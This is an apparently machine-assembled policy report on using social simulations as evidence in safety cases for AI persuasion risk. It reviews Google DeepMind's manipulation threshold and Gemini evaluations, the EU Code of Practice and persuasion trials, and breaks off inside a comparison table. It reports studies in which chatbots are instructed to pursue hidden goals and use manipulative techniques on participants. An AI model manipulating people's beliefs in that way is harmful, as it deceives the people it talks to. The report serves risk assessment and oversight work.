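# Social simulation as evidence in safety cases for AI persuasion risk

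## What is a safety case, and where could a simulation of society enter one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars write them, usually before a decision such as whether to build, license or release a system. Researchers, governments and AI companies have more recently begun to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

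A developer might have to address persuasion risk in a safety case. This is the risk that somebody uses an AI system to change beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm, or that the system does so by itself. The harm would build up across a whole population, which no developer can observe before release. Some researchers therefore build social simulations, which are computer models of many interacting people, to produce spread estimates. A spread estimate is an estimate of how many people an AI-driven belief or behaviour would reach, and how fast. Whether it belongs in a safety case depends on how safety cases work.

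### The four parts of a safety case

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety once meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole, and safety cases developed in response. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends them to AI developers. In the process it describes, the developer writes a case arguing that its system is safe, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator then decides. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

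Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In their illustrative sketch, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the developer has met the objective. Evidence, such as test results or expert judgements, supports the claims at the bottom. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can reach the model online, and the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

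A safety case's objective has to concern outcomes. A developer who shows only that it ran state-of-the-art tests has described a process but has not yet argued that the system is safe. This requirement is hard to meet for persuasion. Buhl and colleagues' examples of catastrophic harm are tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and "significant adverse disruption to the social and political order". Mass manipulation would mostly count as disruption of the social order, which, unlike deaths or financial damage, has no obvious unit, so it is hard even to state the threshold that a spread estimate should stay under.

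Critics say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work. This report uses them for a more modest purpose, to identify which claim a simulation's results would support, because a developer who writes a safety case has to state this for each result.

### A persuasion argument in three boxes

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains a real piece of reasoning about persuasion. The company did not draw it as a diagram, but it fits into three boxes:

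| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | As far as harmful manipulation goes, Gemini 3 Pro is acceptable to deploy. |
| Supporting claim | Gemini 3 Pro has not reached the critical capability level for harmful manipulation. |
| Evidence | In a study of 610 people, the model was not significantly more manipulative than its predecessor, and its results were not near the company's alert thresholds. |

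Google DeepMind defines a critical capability level (CCL) as a capability level at which a model could pose severe risk without mitigations. A model reaches the manipulation CCL, which the company labels exploratory, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this would reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

The study behind the bottom box took place on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. In one group, 421 people talked with a chatbot that was instructed to win them over to a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 people read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured each person's opinion before and after, and recorded whether participants were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. On most measures the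 chatbots moved people more than the flashcards did, but Gemini 3 Pro did not move them significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Each link between a box and the one above it needs a warrant, the stated reason why the lower box supports the upper. The warrant linking the study to the supporting claim is roughly that volunteers in one conversation respond much as real targets would. The warrant linking the supporting claim to the top claim is roughly that a model which cannot sway individuals very much cannot do severe harm to a society. (The wording of the CCL already includes severe harm, so this second step could be placed lower down, but the argument needs it somewhere.) A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a claim, its evidence or the step between them.

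One defeater for the step from individuals to society is that an effect too small for a study to detect could still matter across a population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot changes the vote of one user in 200. That would be about two people in a study of 421 participants, too few to distinguish from noise, but 100,000 people among 20 million users. Whether those scattered votes would decide an election, and whether the people who changed their minds would convince their friends, are questions about a population that a study of separate individuals cannot answer, however well researchers run it.

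### Inability arguments

The reasoning about Gemini 3 Pro is an inability argument. The developer argues that the system cannot cause the harm, so it does not need to show that safeguards would stop it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes this type and three others. In a control argument, the system could do harm but safeguards prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, it could do harm but reliably will not. In a deference argument, credible AI advisers say it is safe.

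Clymer and colleagues describe how to make an inability argument. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, lists ways that users or the system itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the listed strategies. The developer trains the system to do these tasks, to make sure that failure reflects a lack of ability, and shows that it still fails. The developer must also argue that this inability will last as long as the system is in use, and that the red team finds strategies about as well as real attackers would. Because red teams miss things, Clymer and colleagues advise developers to include a margin of safety, for instance by showing that the system struggles even with easier versions of the tasks.

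Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes this reasoning company policy. A model that has reached none of the listed critical capability levels (CCLs) counts as an acceptable risk, and the company prepares a safety case only for a model that has reached one. By that usage, the reasoning about Gemini 3 Pro is not a safety case, though it follows the same logic.

Inability arguments can work only until models cross the dangerous thresholds, which Buhl and colleagues expect to happen if progress continues. Developers will then need another type of argument. For persuasion, inability arguments run into problems earlier, while the model is still below the threshold.

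### Why researchers simulate persuasion

Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges that each tested a single skill, but none of 13 new challenges that simulated an attack from start to finish, and concluded that the model was below its cyber CCL. Such an attack is a chain of steps, so a tester can look for one that the model cannot manage. Mass persuasion is harder to assess because it has no such step. It consists of an enormous number of conversations and posts, each with a small effect, and any one of them can fail without changing the result.

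So testers measure something related instead. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from February, describes the danger as large-scale shifts in public attitudes, but its experiment records shifts of opinion in dialogue. Gemini 3 Pro achieved a successful persuasion rate of 98.8% in that experiment. The same model fell far short of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. Both results may well be right, since the two tests measure different things, but neither test measures public attitudes. In a March post, Google DeepMind (2026) likewise says its manipulation CCL concerns changes "in direct human-AI interactions".

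Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, call testing such systems on a real population "ethically and logistically impractical", which seems fair. They add that manipulators have no ethical scruples about this and can already experiment on people freely. A researcher, however, cannot expose an electorate to a manipulative chatbot, and has no second, identical electorate to use as a control group. Researchers who want to vary one thing at a time are therefore left with simulation.

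### Agent-based models and language-model populations

Social simulation is older than language models. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) defines it as the use of computational models to study how individual thinking, decisions and interaction produce collective phenomena. Two kinds of social simulation matter for persuasion.

In an agent-based model, each simulated person follows explicit rules written by the modeller, such as repeating a rumour once a certain number of other people have repeated it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic illustration of such thresholds in 1978. In a crowd of 100, one person acts unprompted, another acts once one person has acted, another once two have, and so on up to 99, so everybody ends up acting. If the person who was waiting for one other person waits for two instead, the unprompted person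 acts and nobody follows. An average over individuals would barely distinguish the two crowds, yet everybody acts in the first and only one person acts in the second. An agent-based model can show this kind of effect, and anyone can read the rules and trace the outcome back to them. But somebody has to choose the rules and thresholds, and real people are not this simple.

In a language-model population, a language model plays each simulated person. The researcher typically writes a persona for each one, adds a memory of past events and a network of contacts, and lets the agents talk. Puelma Touzel and colleagues built a fictional town with a mayoral election and a working server of the social network Mastodon. They then instructed one agent to help a candidate through disinformation and other underhand means. In a town of 20 agents, the rival candidate's early lead was mostly gone after five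 half-hour steps. The lead also disappeared in the run without a manipulator, but more slowly. In a town of 100 agents, the manipulator made little difference. Puelma Touzel and colleagues suspect that one manipulator was spread too thin. They ran each of their three conditions only once at each town size, so chance could also explain much of what they saw.

Language-model populations are attractive because they don't require reducing people to a handful of rules, but the agents' fluency is the main reason for suspicion. Li and Tao warn that an agent can produce a convincing transcript even when the decision process behind it is wrong. The ethics statement of *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) includes a related caution against reading simulated states as verified psychological attributes of real individuals.

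### Four roles a simulation could play

The general idea of a safety case does not exclude simulations. Buhl and colleagues count mathematical models as a type of evidence, although their example, a forecast of how much an AI system will improve after release, is very different from a model of a society. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects developers to combine several types of evidence, including sociotechnical evidence about the deployment context and potential harms.

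Simulations could also fill a gap in Google DeepMind's framework. The company advises against very costly security measures for models at the manipulation CCL because, it argues, the harm would unfold relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. These are claims about how a population behaves over time, and the framework cites no evidence for them.

A simulation could play four roles in a safety case. They are easiest to tell apart by asking what would happen to the case if the simulation were wrong.

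1. Direct evidence for a claim. The developer claims that a campaign using its model would change fewer than 50,000 votes, say, and cites a spread estimate. If the simulation is wrong, the claim loses its support.
2. Source of a number used elsewhere in the argument. Suppose the developer claims that its staff would detect and shut down a campaign within three days, and has run drills to prove it. Somebody still has to supply the number of people whom a campaign reaches in three days. If that number comes from a simulation, any error in it passes into the conclusion, where a reviewer who is busy checking the drills may not notice it.
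3. Generator of scenarios to test. In the simulation, a manipulator does unusually well by starting with small local groups, a tactic that had not occurred to the red team. The team then tries the tactic on the real system. The weight rests on that later test, so a poor simulation mostly wastes time. This changes if the developer goes on to argue that the simulation turned up every tactic worth testing, because the simulation is then evidence for a claim after all.
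4. Background for the reader. The developer includes a simulated curve to explain why early detection matters, and offers it as proof of nothing. This is supporting context. If the simulation is wrong, the argument stands as before, at least on paper. A vivid curve may sway a reviewer whatever its official status.

How much a simulation can contribute to a safety case depends on three questions. Can a spread estimate serve as evidence for a claim, or only as context? If it can be evidence, how much confidence should it add? And are simulations better at showing that a persuasion risk is credible enough to act on than at showing that it is low enough to accept?

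## What must a developer show about persuasion risk today?

European Union law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce the models' "systemic risks", and the official guidance lists mass manipulation as one of these risks. Some developers also have their own safety policies on persuasion.

The EU's AI Act imposes the duty but gives little detail. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) provides the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer may meet its duties in some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of having met them.

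Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Code seems unchanged. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a legal analysis from October, still uses the original numbering, but it covers only one of the Code's commitments, so it would not reveal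 a small amendment elsewhere.

### From identifying the risk to estimating it

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, however likely it considers them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over AI, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as deliberate efforts to distort what people believe or do, aimed either at "large populations" or at individuals who make high-stakes decisions. A developer could study the danger to a decision-maker by observing conversations with individuals, but nobody can test the danger to large populations before release.

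After identifying the risk, the developer writes scenarios in which it occurs and then evaluates the model. Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations and gives example methods, including red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps human users, and "simulations". The glossary does not define "simulations", which could cover a mock computer network for testing hacking skills, a chatbot that plays a single user, or a town of 100 simulated voters. A developer may therefore submit a social simulation but is not required to.

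Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which means setting out the pathways by which the risk could lead to harm. In one pathway for manipulation, a political group might use the model to write to two million voters. Some of them change their minds, some of those persuade their friends, and the election result changes. Studies of individuals can inform the step where voters change their minds, but only something like a spread estimate can do so for the step where they persuade their friends.

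Under Measure 3.4, the developer then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a probability distribution, a single word such as "moderate", or a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact". A developer can therefore complete the analysis without giving any figure for spread. This leniency is defensible, since an unsupported precise number would be worse than an honest rating of "moderate". But it also lets the developer base the population-level step on an expert's hunch, which a reviewer can hardly check.

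### Deciding that the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define risk tiers for manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. A developer may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four named risks, which include manipulation.

The developer also has to justify how its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable. In a safety case, this justification is called a warrant, and it connects a measurement of what the model can do with a conclusion about what would happen to society. Defining the tiers by capability makes them easier to measure, but the developer still has to address the effects on society to explain why a model below a tier is safe.

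The developer also adds a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, safeguards that fail and errors in the assessment itself. Samwald and colleagues give the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider when setting it. For a spread estimate, that would mean a record of how earlier estimates compared with what real campaigns achieved. A developer without such a record has little basis for choosing one margin over another.

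Measure 7.2 then requires the developer to justify in detail, in a report to the AI Office, why the risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The result is close to a safety case, with the acceptance criteria as its objective, the justification as its argument, the evaluations as its evidence, and the stated conditions as part of its scope. This requirement applies even to a model far below any dangerous tier.

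Martino Lena objects that developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these are their own choices. This slightly overstates the freedom the Code allows, because signatories must justify their acceptance criteria and record the key decisions in their risk assessment. The complaint about comparability is harder to answer, because two companies could define their manipulation tiers so differently that the AI Office could not tell which had accepted more risk.

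### Valid for the model, or for society?

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires model evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A developer might, for example, submit a simulation in which its new model tries to swing an election among a population of language models.

Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting. The glossary suggests large samples and repeated runs under varied conditions. The simulated mayoral election by Puelma Touzel and colleagues would not meet this standard because it had only one run per condition at each town size, but a company with enough computing power could easily do better. Reproducibility means that other researchers obtain consistent results from the same data and code. A simulation can also meet this standard, as long as the language model behind the simulated voters remains available.

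The difficulty lies in external validity, which Samwald and colleagues define as results being usable "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". "Model" here means the general-purpose AI model under assessment, so the definition requires the AI's behaviour to carry over to the real world. It does not mention the behaviour of the people the AI talks to.

Suppose the new model writes exactly the same messages in the simulation as it would in a real campaign. By the letter of the definition, the evaluation is externally valid. Now suppose that simulated voters pass on one message in ten, while real voters pass on one in fifty. The spread estimate is then badly wrong, although the evaluation has met the standard. (The error could just as well go the other way, with real voters passing on more than the simulated ones.)

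A strict reviewer would have some grounds to dispute this. The glossary suggests documenting how the test environment diverges from the real world, and simulated voters are part of that environment. Measure 3.2 also requires methods that suit the risk, and the Code is to be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore reasonably insist on evidence about the simulated voters. However, documenting a divergence does not show that it has no effect on the result.

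The Code leaves a second gap, which may matter more. The stricter standard in Appendix 3.1 applies to model evaluations. If the developer presents the same simulation as risk modelling under Measure 3.3, the only explicit standard is that the method be at least state of the art, which the glossary explains as the forefront of relevant research. In a young field, even methods at the forefront can be far from reliable. A spread estimate also fits more naturally under risk modelling, which covers the pathway from the model to the harm. The two categories overlap, so the AI Office could still apply the stricter standard, but the Code does not clearly require it to.

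### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Among company policies, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes the most explicit attempt to define when persuasion becomes dangerous. Version 3.1, from April 2026, contains a single, still exploratory critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation. To reach it, a model must be able to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this must reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind uses "additional" to mean beyond what would happen without generative AI.

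A study with volunteers can test a model's power to persuade, because that power shows in conversations. The condition about harm, though, is a claim about a population. Expected harm is the sum of the sizes of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability, so estimating it requires knowing roughly how many people the model reaches, how many of them act differently as a result, and what those actions lead to.

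The invented chatbot that changes the vote of one user in 200 would change 100 votes if it had 20,000 users and 100,000 votes if it had 20 million. Its persuasive ability is the same in both cases, but the expected harm is far greater with 20 million users, because 100 votes hardly ever decide an election. Whether a model has reached the CCL therefore depends partly on its users and their society, even though the company describes CCLs as levels of capability.

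Google DeepMind could reply that it sets the threshold at the point where severe harm would follow under any realistic release. That would be sensible, but finding that point requires a model of the population, either a computer simulation or an expert's mental model.

The company's advice on security also rests on population-level assumptions. It recommends protecting a model at the manipulation CCL against insiders and well-resourced hackers who do not work for a state. It rejects costlier protection partly because it expects the harm to be slow. A false belief that takes three weeks to spread is slow compared with a cyber attack, but it could still affect an election three weeks away. A simulation could at least show how the outcome depends on how fast the correction spreads relative to the rumour.

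Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover CBRN weapons, AI research and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). Manipulation has none so far, so it has no intermediate step between needing no safety case and needing a full one. Google DeepMind may add more levels as its understanding of the threats develops.

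Once a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), the company may also consider what rival models can do, on the reasoning that a new release adds little risk if another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This reasoning is poorly suited to a harm that accumulates across a population. Five companies with equally persuasive models could each truthfully argue that their own adds little to the risk from the other four, while voters would be exposed to all five.

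### How the company applied it to Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025 Google DeepMind used the previous version of its framework to assess Gemini 3 Pro. It concluded that the model had not reached the CCL for manipulation, based on two results from the study with volunteers. The model showed no significant increase over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it scored well below the alert thresholds, which are meant to warn developers before a model reaches a CCL.

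The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence of safety. It does not establish that the older model was safe, and each model in a long series could be slightly more persuasive than the last without any single step being statistically significant. A fixed alert threshold would catch this drift, but the framework allows the company to move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if a review finds the model still distant from the CCL. So the conclusion depends on whether the alert threshold is in the right place, which depends on how much individual persuasion it takes to harm a society.

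Google DeepMind has a method for this kind of step for cyber attacks. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, asked one or two experts about each to estimate the cost of every phase, and estimated how much of each phase AI could automate. Every number is open to dispute, but the method connects test results to harm. For manipulation, the company started from an existing classification of harms, which includes damage to democracy, and concentrated on high-risk domains that its own experts judged "least remote". Its report describes no counterpart to the cost estimates. A social simulation could contribute most here, and the need for one may grow, since the company says its updated method assesses expected real-world harm more directly.

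Google DeepMind used a simple simulation in which one chatbot played a user with a decision to make and Gemini 3 Pro talked with it, sometimes under instructions to help and sometimes under instructions to persuade. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro under both sets of instructions. Google DeepMind took this as evidence of how often the model attempts manipulation, and used human participants to find out whether the attempts work. This was a careful use of the method, but it was far from a social simulation because the simulated user never talked to anyone else. The company's conclusion about Gemini 3 Pro does not rest on a spread estimate.

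Under a rule in the same report, if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, given the evidence and threat models it has, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. The company initially could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CCL for CBRN weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it was below that level.

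Under this rule, doubt counts against the model. If a simulated campaign spread alarmingly and the company found the simulation credible, it would have a reason to add safeguards even without proof that a real campaign would do the same. The difficulty is deciding how much doubt is enough. The threshold for manipulation is so loosely defined that a determined critic could say of almost any capable model that nobody has ruled the danger out. The rule works only if the company can dismiss far-fetched scenarios, and for manipulation the company relies on expert judgement.

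Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about eleven pages to its assessment against the manipulation CCL, compared with about five for CBRN weapons and two for cyber attacks. But its chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyber attacks and CBRN weapons and none for manipulation. This suggests that Google's case on manipulation still relies mainly on inability.

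### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework, the policy in which it sets thresholds for severe risks. Persuasion had been one of the original categories. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

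A risk remains after a company removes it from the framework, but what the company has to show changes. A developer that relies on usage rules and investigations needs to argue that it would catch a harmful campaign in time, and no longer that its model is weak at persuasion. This is a control argument, and it depends on how many people a campaign reaches before somebody stops it. A spread estimate could supply that number. Data from past influence operations could also help, but those operations mostly used weaker models, and the data omit operations that investigators never discovered.

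In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous. It was consulting experts, but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. That version therefore set no threshold for testing a model's persuasiveness. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then.

The EU Code leaves less room for either choice. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has explained how its safety practices line up with the Code. A company that relies on the Code has to define measurable tiers for harmful manipulation and justify them to the AI Office, whether or not its main safety policy covers persuasion. The public may see little of this reasoning, because under Measure 10.2 signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and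 model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a spread estimate that outside researchers never get to examine.

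## How is a spread estimate produced?

To produce a spread estimate, a researcher starts with the effect of one AI conversation on one person, then estimates how long the effect lasts, how many people have such a conversation, and how many others each persuaded person persuades. The final step converts the number of persuaded people into an amount of harm. Experiments have measured the effect of a single conversation well, but have only partly measured how long it lasts and how many people have one. For onward persuasion and the conversion to harm, researchers rely mostly on assumptions, some of which they build into simulations.

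### The effect of one conversation

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about a nonpolitical topic. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, after adjusting for their initial ratings.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design in three of its four experiments, which together covered 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. On ten British policy questions, AI systems moved people by about 14 points in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000, moved people by about 8 points. The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of claims it made. It made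 about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers held it to human message length and typing speed. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The size of the persuasive effect depends on the model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 issues with tens of thousands of British adults. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size but with different post-training, shifted people's views by 8.6 and 11.8 points. An estimate from one version of a model can therefore be about a quarter too low for the next.

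The persuasive effect also depends on the question. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, AI raised support for a pro-immigration policy by 20 percentage points, and a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the more than 2,300 American participants shifted by less than four points out of 100 on average, whichever candidate the chatbot supported. However, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade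 voters* that effects reached double digits in a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure. A researcher who used the 14-point figure from policy questions to simulate a presidential election would overstate the first link more than threefold.

A 14-point average shift could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, and a simulation that counts persuaded people has to distinguish the two. Chen, Kalla and Le avoid this problem by counting how many people support the policy at all, but somebody who moves from indifference to mild support then counts as much as a convert.

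Google DeepMind's experiments cover the widest range of settings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method behind the Gemini 3 Pro assessment to nine studies with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of the participants again read one-sided cards instead of chatting. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which was pursuing a hidden goal. For half of them, it was also told to use manipulative techniques. In the investment studies, participants could then stake part of a bonus on the investments they had chosen.

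The chatbot clearly beat the cards on investments, beat them less consistently on policy, and was weakest on health. On health, the chatbot without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. In the policy studies, manipulative instructions raised the share of the chatbot's messages with manipulative cues from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not make it more successful. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so data from British voters are a poor basis for simulating Indian voters.

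Because the control group read one-sided cards, these studies measure what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading material. To simulate a campaign that reaches people who would otherwise have heard nothing, a researcher needs the effect compared with no persuasion at all, which these studies do not give. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's announcement of the results, cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". Participants in such studies are paid for their attention, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that those in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them.

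### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the election experiments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chatbot initially raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and that about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

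The longest follow-up dates from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so between 3% and 26% of the original effect may have remained. The researchers had also found that a chatbot could get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, but they found no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

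A simulation in which persuaded people stay persuaded would therefore overstate the lasting effect about sevenfold over such a period. The error would be small for a campaign in the last week before an election. The trials provide much less evidence about people who talk to a chatbot every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

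### How many people have the conversation

Outside an experiment, where people haven't already agreed to talk to the chatbot, somebody has to get them to start. Chen and colleagues tried this with an ad on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would lead to 1.1 million conversations. If those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, they would yield about 57,000 votes.

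This is a small spread estimate in itself, and its weakest assumption is easy to find. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would be just as effective outside the survey as inside it, although their own transcripts suggested that survey participants engaged more than people who came through the advertisement. They were much harsher on conventional video advertising. When they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to real life, the median answer was 14% and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If the same discount applied to chatbots, the 57,000 votes would shrink to about 8,000 at the median, with a range from 570 to 34,000. (The experts were judging YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. People who choose to talk to a chatbot may well be more attentive, so the right discount could be smaller.)

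The estimate also covers only one way of reaching people. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If a change by its developer or an intruder made one of these chatbots favour a candidate, no advertising would be needed, and more than a hundred times as many people could be exposed as in the Meta scenario. A developer has to decide which scenario the safety case covers before running any simulation, and this decision may affect the result more than anything in the simulation.

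### How many others each persuaded person persuades

Let R be the average number of other people whom each persuaded person persuades. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. Suppose a chatbot persuades 10,000 people directly, which would take 200,000 conversations with an effect of 5 percentage points, and suppose R is 0.90. The first 10,000 persuade 9,000 others, who persuade 8,100, who persuade 7,290, and so on. If N is the number first persuaded, the total is

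N + RN + R²N + R³N + … = N / (1 − R), as long as R is below 1.

To see why, let T be the total. Everyone except the first N people was persuaded by someone else counted in T, so T = N + RT. Solving for T gives the formula.

| R | Total persuaded, starting from 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.50 | 20,000 |
| 0.90 | 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 200,000 |
| 0.99 | 1,000,000 |

An error of 5% in the number first persuaded changes the total by 5%, but raising R from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total. The formula fails when R is above 1, because each round is then larger than the one before and the sum has no limit. For R = 1.1, it gives minus 100,000 people. Real spread would still stop, but only when it ran short of people who could be persuaded. The total would then depend mainly on the population and hardly on how many people the chatbot itself had persuaded.

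The formula also leaves out time. If each round takes a week, about 41,000 people hold the belief after four weeks with R at 0.90, and about 45,000 with R at 0.95. The two campaigns would look nearly the same at that point, although one will end up twice as large. The exact value of R therefore matters less than the table suggests for an election four weeks away, but it matters a great deal for a slow change in public attitudes.

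None of the trials described above measured R. The trials and their follow-ups collected data only from the people in the conversations, not from their friends. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that one-to-one studies only partly address manipulation of groups or societies.

The trials offer only mixed hints about how well persuasion spreads from person to person. If AI persuades through the number of claims it makes, a person who repeats the argument to a friend should be less persuasive, because they will remember only a few of those claims. On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and all their persuaders were strangers, so their results may understate how persuasive a friend would be. Fading also limits spread, since people who have returned to their old opinion will not pass on the new one.

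A trial could measure R in principle. Researchers would randomly assign people to a persuasive or a neutral chat and later survey the friends of both groups. Suppose the chatbot persuades one participant in seven and everyone has 20 friends. About 0.64% of the friends would change their minds because of the chatbot if R were 0.90, and about 0.68% if R were 0.95. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to survey millions of friends. They would not need such precision if R were low, because any value between 0.05 and 0.15 gives a total between 10,500 and 11,800. A modest trial could therefore be very informative if it showed that R is far below 1, but it would leave the total very uncertain if R is close to 1.

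### What simulations measure

Simulations are meant to fill this gap, since simulated people can talk to each other and the researcher can record everything. Three recent simulations show what such records contain. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated influence campaigns by groups of AI agents on a social media platform. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) is a study of how one or two persuaders shift the opinions of other language-model agents. In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) compared ways of moderating false news.

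| | Olejnik and colleagues | *Belief Cascades* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 civilians, plus 1,000 campaign accounts | 18 to 42 agents | 50 agents at the start, with up to two more joining at each of 40 steps |
| Network | Simulated platform where accounts follow each other | Five real Twitter networks, without the users' identities | Artificial network in which a few accounts have very many followers |
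| Outcome | Change in average belief on a scale from 0 to 10 | Each agent's stance from 0 to 1 after each of ten rounds | Likes, shares and comments on true and false news |
| Comparison | The same population without the campaign, in 13 matched pairs of runs | One persuader against two opposing persuaders | No fact-checking against three kinds of fact-checking |
| Check against people | None | None | 204 people's reactions to posts, but not how posts spread |

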